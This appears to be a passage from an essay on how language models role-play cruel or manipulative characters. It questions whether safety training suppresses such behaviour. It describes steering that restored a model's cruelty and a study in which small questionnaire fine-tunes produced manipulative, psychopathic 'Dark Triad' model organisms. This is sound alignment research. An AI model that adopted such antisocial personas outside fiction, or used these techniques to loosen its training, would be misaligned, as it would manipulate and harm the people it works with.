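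Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training and argue that it points to a limited understanding of social behaviour. Their experiment can't establish that safety training is the cause, because it doesn't compare any model before and after that training. Their figures also give some reason to doubt that models fail specifically at antisocial traits. Loyal characters lost 3.42 to 3.74 points on average, depending on how moral the character was, while cruel ones lost 3.33 to 3.46. Loyalty and cunning may both be hard to show in a short scene.

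The second claim depends on equating acting out a character's values with attributing values to that character. A model may be able to predict exactly what the fairy queen would do and still not do it when speaking as her. The scoring method suggests that models can make such predictions, because it relied on a language model to detect that a manipulator had given away a secret too easily. Gemma also broke character as Damien Kross until steering restored the cruelty, so the network still had the capacity to play him.

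Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) offer further evidence of reluctance in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They fine-tuned leading models on psychological questionnaires that measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency towards strategic manipulation). Training on as few as 36 items made the models behave more like antisocial people on other tests. So few examples could hardly have taught the models how such people think, which suggests that they already knew and that safety training had not removed the knowledge.

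One could check this by giving a model the fairy queen's scene twice, once to play her and once to predict her next move from a list. A model that predicts well but plays her badly understands her but tends not to act on that understanding, while one that does both badly has lost the understanding or never had it. Running both tests before and after a persona edit would show whether the edit changed the model's understanding or its tendency to act on it.

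Psychologists already measure people's ability to recognize others' emotions separately from their tendency to share them. Lulla and colleagues gave 318 volunteers a questionnaire that scores both, along with pleasure in other people's pain. This pleasure linked the three dark traits more than any failure to recognize emotions did. If people can understand suffering and enjoy it, a model could also understand cruelty without being cruel.
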